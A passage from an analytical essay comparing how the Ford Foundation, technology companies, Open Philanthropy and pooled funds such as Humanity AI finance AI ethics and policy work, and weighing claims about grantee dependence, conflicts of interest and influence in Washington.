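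This counts strongly against the idea that people funded by Ford cannot criticise foundations. There is also no sign that anyone suffered for the criticism. New America, whose Open Technology Institute had co-led the study, began hosting the university network a year later. Hanna, one of the critics in the 2022 interview, joined DAIR the same year.

Still, this evidence comes only from people who spoke up. A small nonprofit that kept quiet for fear of losing its grant would leave no record. The funders of *#MoreThanCode* had also paid to hear what practitioners thought. Anonymous interviews with current, former and rejected grantees would be a better test. A funder can also tolerate criticism without changing course. In 2019 Ford, Hewlett and New America gave the university network a name that about four in five of the people who filled in the worksheet had not chosen for themselves.

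### The 2026 change of strategy

Ford is changing its grantmaking in a way that will test how much its grantees depend on it. On 22 October 2026 it announced that it would reorganise its giving around the foundations of democracy. According to Lake, its grants will fall into seven areas: racial justice, gender equality, safety and justice, inclusive economies, global cooperation, information as a public good, and the rule of law and democratic governance. None of these is named for technology, which until now has had its own programme.

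AI work could fit into several of Ford's seven areas. Research on AI-generated disinformation would suit information as a public good, which the retired federal judge J. Michael Luttig (2026), in *The Ford Foundation and Its President Heather Gerken Answer America's Call*, describes in terms of a healthy "information and media environment". Research on risk scores in criminal courts would fit better under safety and justice or racial justice, and work on software that monitors workers might come under inclusive economies. Ford could therefore keep funding most of the field's subjects without a technology programme, or it could drop many of them. The names of the areas don't show which it will do, and Ford will publish its strategies for them in stages during 2027.

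Ford has given grantees general assurances. From January 2027, its staff will work in three temporary units that maintain existing grants while preparing new ones, and Gerken has ruled out a pause in grantmaking. Some programmes will eventually close, but Ford declined to tell Pollard which grantees would lose money. Nick Turner, Ford's executive vice president for programs, said it was "too early to say" but promised that Ford would leave fields responsibly. Pollard's account does not mention AI.

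In November Ford announced firmer commitments. At least half of its annual programme budget will go to general operating support lasting three to five years, and from 2028 another 5 per cent will go to strengthening organisations. The 50 per cent minimum is not directly comparable with Walker's 80 per cent, because it covers only multiyear grants, while Walker was counting all general operating support, including one-year grants. The new commitments should reduce dependence in the short run for organisations that keep their funding, since they can plan several years ahead, but they do nothing for those that Ford drops.

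Ford also plans to make larger grants. Unless its budget grows as fast as the average grant, it will have to support fewer organisations. For example, if the average grant rose by a third and the budget stayed the same, Ford could make only three-quarters as many grants. Small AI groups could lose funding even if Ford spent as much on AI as before.

The change also makes the other two charges easier to test. Ford's influence was hard to separate from the general growth of interest in AI while both pushed in the same direction, but Ford's priorities have now shifted and AI is no less important. If its grantees begin to describe bias and surveillance as threats to democracy in 2027 and 2028, and similar organisations without Ford money do not, that would be good evidence that Ford sets the field's terms. If grantees also drop projects that don't fit the seven areas, that would be evidence that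 Ford sets its subjects too. And if groups that lose their grants shrink or close while comparable groups carry on, the charge of dependence will be much harder to dismiss.

The comparison will be imperfect. Many people have their own reasons to worry about democracy, and Ford's technology staff have used this language too. In the Ford Foundation's 2026 release *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, Lori McGlinchey, the director of the Technology and Society programme, praised people working "to align technology with our democratic values". Some organisations may also lose a direct grant but still receive Ford's money through Humanity AI, the pooled fund, which would make them look more independent than they were.

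## Comparing Ford with technology companies and risk-focused funders

Researchers who refused Ford's money would need to find other funding, which comes with its own pressures. The most important alternatives are the technology companies whose products the field studies and the funders that worry about catastrophe from advanced AI. The best known of these risk-focused funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

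Funders can be compared by the size of their grants, the conditions they attach, their financial stake in the findings, how much they disclose, and whether they pay for people to work in government. A company might give a large sum with no conditions and still own the product under study.

### What company money paid for

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, reported that 58 per cent of AI ethics faculty had taken money directly from large technology companies. The figure covers only tenure-track computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto who had at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020. Of these 49 professors, 33 had published CVs or websites with enough information to determine their funding, and 19 of those had received a grant or award from at least one of 14 companies at some point in their careers.

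The 58 per cent figure represents 19 out of 33. Those 19 are 39 per cent of all 49, and the share would be 71 per cent if the other 16 had all taken company money. A small award from years earlier counts the same as a large current grant, and the money need not have paid for the work on ethics. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted company support during graduate study and past jobs, including internships, the total rose to 32 of the 33.

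In the same study, 48 of the 83 AI professors at the four universities whose funding was known had taken company money, which is also 58 per cent. The companies therefore seem to have been paying for AI research in general rather than seeking out people who wrote about ethics. That doesn't make the ethics researchers any more independent, and Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money can bias research without anyone intending it, though they say they can't prove an intention to influence. Their sample leaves out the lawyers, sociologists and advocates who do much of the field's work. It also dates from the late 2010s, before the AI boom that followed ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how much company money the field takes now.

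Companies have also paid for the field's meetings. Google sponsored its main conference, now called FAccT, in each of the first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook did so in two. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) objected to this sponsorship and to a paper the conference published in 2021. In that paper, researchers at Northeastern University audited software from Pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants. Pymetrics funded the researchers, who agreed to check only criteria the company had specified. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive.

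This condition is much tighter than any in the Ford grants described earlier. Pymetrics had a direct financial stake in the result, limited the questions the researchers could examine, and helped write up the findings. In return, the researchers got access to source code that the company normally kept secret. Ford could have paid for the same audit but could not have provided that access. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge the problem and suggest laws requiring companies to let unaffiliated academics examine their systems.

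Young and colleagues support their case by comparing it with medicine, where reviews of many clinical trials have found that company-sponsored research tends to favour the sponsor. They have no comparable body of AI audits, so their argument relies on this analogy and one detailed example. They also overstate the earlier study's findings, citing it for the claim that "a large majority" of AI ethics faculty at top American departments had received company funding. The study found a modest majority, 19 out of 33, and one of its four universities is Canadian.

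Disclosure was weak too. Members of the FAccT community complained in 2021 that authors didn't have to declare their funding. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt once cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. They also describe a law professor who joined the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, after Google had indirectly funded his or her research. Ford's disclosure has gaps, but it must at least list its grants in its tax returns.

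### AI Now's move from Google to foundations

The AI Now Institute has received both company and foundation money. Meredith Whittaker co-founded it while working at Google and directed what Whittaker calls "significant Google money" to critical work outside the company. In an interview that Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues published in *Economies of Virtue* (2022), Whittaker says that Google's policy staff commonly helped shape papers by friendly academics, whom the company was probably also funding, and that the results then appeared in executives' speeches. Whittaker was in a good position to know this but was not neutral, having led protests against Google's work for the Pentagon before leaving in 2019.

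AI Now still became a strong critic of the industry. Its serious trouble came from its host, New York University. Whittaker says the engineering school warned the institute to align its views with those of other engineering centres. In early 2021 the school told it to find another home. Late that year the university said it would keep all of the institute's gift money, more than $4 million, which Whittaker describes as "effectively stolen".

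Whittaker's explanation is that the school wanted money from technology companies and AI Now was in the way. Whittaker says a university would clearly prefer the $15 million that Schmidt had just given Yale for a new AI centre to a $250,000 Ford grant that pays for "a couple of postdocs". Schmidt's gift was 60 times larger, which illustrates what might tempt a dean. But it went to another university and came from a former Google executive rather than from Google, so the ratio doesn't compare Ford's total support for AI Now with anything that NYU received or turned down.

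NYU does not appear to have answered Whittaker publicly. NYU Tandon's *Harvard is asking corporations to fill its federal funding gap* reports that Tandon's dean, Juan de Pablo, put the private sector's share of research funds at about 5 per cent. De Pablo also said that the university had partnerships with Meta, Google and Microsoft and was working to secure others. The low share weakens the explanation that the university couldn't risk offending the companies, though the search for new partners supports it. Neither statement addresses the dispute itself, and both came after the Trump administration's cuts to federal research grants, which gave universities a new reason to look for company money.

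Whittaker says the foundations were "extremely supportive" during the dispute but harshly criticizes how foundations give. According to Whittaker, researchers have to perform for small sums each year and promise "a bunch of deliverables" in return, while rich donors on the right give more, give it steadily and leave people alone. The complaint is about foundations in general, and Ford's grant records fit the part about small sums better than the part about conditions. Ford gave DAIR core support for more than two years at a time, but even its direct grant to AI Now in November 2025 was only $367,500.

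Since mid-2022 the AI Now Institute has been an independent organisation that takes no money from companies. It says that its foundation grants are generally not tied to particular projects and that no funder dictates its findings. Grantees would be expected to say so, but foundations did keep a critic of the industry going after it had lost its university home and given up company money. AI Now therefore relies on foundations, including Ford, for the kind of support that it once got from several sources.

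### Risk-focused money in Washington

Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where giving does the most good. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe it as the main grantmaker for reducing extreme risks from AI and report that it had made $330 million in such grants by 2023.

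Politico found in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Three senators who led the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

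Its think-tank grants were much larger. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, and relied almost entirely on this funder. The RAND Corporation received more than $15 million in 2023 for research on AI and biosecurity, to be spent at its chief executive's discretion. Such a condition-free grant resembles Ford's general support, but Ford's four recorded grants for DAIR and its projects total $4.35 million, less than a twentieth of what the Georgetown centre received.

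Two academics who study present harms told Politico that the network was steering Congress towards speculative dangers. Deborah Raji of Berkeley feared it would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said the agenda was "all kind of hidden". Both also worried about licences for companies that build advanced AI, which several people in the network favoured. Licensing might protect large companies from competition, because they could meet the requirements more easily than small ones.

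Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, rejected most of this, saying that the organisation took no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows and also funded people who didn't share its concern about catastrophe. Levine thought rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden rich companies and help smaller ones. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that it didn't screen applicants for their beliefs or send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, which partly undercuts Zwetsloot's claim about screening. It also wrote there that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

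Open Philanthropy's financial ties to AI companies are harder to dismiss. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on Anthropic's board at the time of the investigation. Levine said that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work rather than an investment, and that the officer had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. His promise addresses personal enrichment, but the funder would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well. Campos and Schiff see a real potential for conflicts of interest, because close ties to AI companies may make it harder to fund work those companies would regard as hostile.

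None of this settles whether the risks are real, because a funder with a conflict of interest can still be right about them. The academics who called the danger science fiction were also speaking in 2023, about systems much weaker than today's.

Campos and Schiff trace the split between the AI ethics and AI safety camps to a disagreement about priorities that later turned personal. Ethics researchers thought extreme risk was overblown and a distraction from existing harms, while some in the safety camp thought those harms were minor compared with extinction. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, some ethics researchers asked why he had not spoken up when Google forced out Timnit Gebru. Yet the camps share several aims, including independent audits, privacy and protection from manipulation. Campos and Schiff find it odd that safety funders have formed alliances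 with the companies but have largely failed to do so with ethics researchers, who seem like more natural allies.

### Whether Ford works in the same way

Six years before Horizon existed, Ford and its NetGain partners helped pay for a similar fellowship, which places technologists in Congress. When Politico asked about conflicts of interest, Levine and Zwetsloot both cited TechCongress, which appears to be the same fellowship, as an example of another group doing what Horizon did. In both programs, an outside funder pays for an expert to work in an understaffed office, and the fellow leaves with experience that few others have.

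Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. Ford would have trouble meeting that standard too. It founded the civil rights table, which it credits with bans on facial recognition, and a Ford-backed fellow who drafted a bill on biased algorithms would be working on a subject where Ford has a clear position. Stretton also objected to fellows shaping laws that their backers could profit from, which applies much less to Ford. Its $18 billion endowment presumably includes some technology shares, as most large portfolios do, but a ban on one kind of software would hardly affect its value.

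Both funders also support groups that brief lawmakers. In August 2023 Ford approved $1.33 million in core support for the Algorithmic Justice League. The next month the league held an event on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights with the ACLU, Public Citizen and Data for Black Lives. In both cases the funder chose people whose views it already knew, but there is no sign that Ford asked for the briefing and no proof that Open Philanthropy dictated what the Georgetown centre told Congress.

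The two sides differ mainly in how concentrated they are. Raji described the civil rights groups as a loose alliance facing a side with more money and better organisation. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all the income of a major think tank, while the Ford grantees described here usually had other foundations funding them too. Nobody seems to have counted the people in government whose posts Ford has helped to pay for, so it would be rash to conclude that there are fewer of them than on the other side. Outsiders would find them difficult to count, because fellows are identified by their programme rather than by its donors. David Skaggs, a former congressman, made this complaint about Horizon.

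The ethics side may have been outspent in Washington, but governments still listened to it. The Federal Trade Commission invited AI Now's leaders to advise it on AI in 2021, and Whittaker became a senior adviser there. Campos and Schiff also note that AI ethics has had unusual success in policy for such a young subject, and that most government AI strategies discuss it at length.

### What the sums count

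Vice President Kamala Harris announced in November 2023 that ten foundations, including Ford, had committed more than $200 million to AI work in the public interest. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and several others from the earlier group, launched Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years. These totals are joint pledges, so they can't be directly compared with grants that a single funder has already made.

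| Source of the money | Amount | Period | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI, ten foundations | $500 million | Five years from 2025 | A pledge, covering members' own grants and a pooled fund |
| Humanity AI's pooled fund | $8 million | 2026 | Grants to 12 organisations |
| Humanity AI's open call | $10 million | Opened September 2026 | Money on offer to applicants |
| Ford's Technology and Society programme | $56.8 million | 2023 | Grants, including work unrelated to AI |
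| Open Philanthropy | $330 million | 2016 to 2023 | Grants on extreme risks from AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | $50 million | 2026 | Grants to 163 nonprofits, mainly to explore uses of AI |

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year. Open Philanthropy's past spending averages a little over $40 million a year, but its current level is probably higher because it had sharply increased its spending on AI policy by 2023. Comparing pledged spending with past spending therefore does not show that the foundations now outspend Open Philanthropy by more than two to one.

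Much of the pledge may not be new money. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, members make grants from their own budgets and also contribute to the pooled fund. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) reports that each member must support at least one of five areas: democracy, education, culture, work or security. Ford's direct grant to AI Now, approved a month after the launch, could therefore count towards the $500 million even if Ford would have made it anyway. Similarly, the $18 million announced in 2016 consisted mostly of earlier grants.

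Ford's share of the $500 million isn't public. If the ten members gave equal amounts, Ford would pay $10 million a year, about 1.4 per cent of the $700 million it expects to award in 2027. Equal shares are unlikely because the members differ so much in size, so this estimate gives only a sense of scale.

The pooled fund's grants are easier to trace. The Ford Foundation announced "more than $18 million in new grants" in 2026, but only $8 million of that had recipients. Ten organisations got $500,000 each, among them AI Now, DAIR and the Center for Democracy and Technology, all of which also have direct Ford grants. The remaining $3 million went to a project led by Data & Society on giving communities a say in AI. The fund presents itself as a counterweight to the industry, but another of the ten was the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped to found in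 2016. The human rights group Access Now later left the partnership, saying it had not changed its member companies' attitudes.

The other $10 million was for an open call that Humanity AI (2026) launched in September for community-led projects. Proposals must concern education, work or culture. That leaves out democracy and security, the other two areas in the original pledge, where work on police surveillance or risk scores in courts would naturally fit. Among projects that depend on AI models, those that use open models get priority. These conditions on subject and method matter more to a small group applying for the first time than to an established grantee with core support.

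Company-linked money can come with fewer conditions. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the maker of ChatGPT, gave $50 million in unrestricted grants averaging about $307,000, after an earlier round of the same size in 2025. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), recipients may use any company's tools or none. The foundation gave away as much in one year as Ford's Catalyst Fund was meant to provide in three. But the money is for local services, arts groups and news organisations that want to explore how AI could help them, and a funder with ties to an AI company has an interest in more people finding uses for AI. Because the grants are unrestricted, a newsroom could use one to investigate OpenAI, but the fund did not select newsrooms for that purpose.
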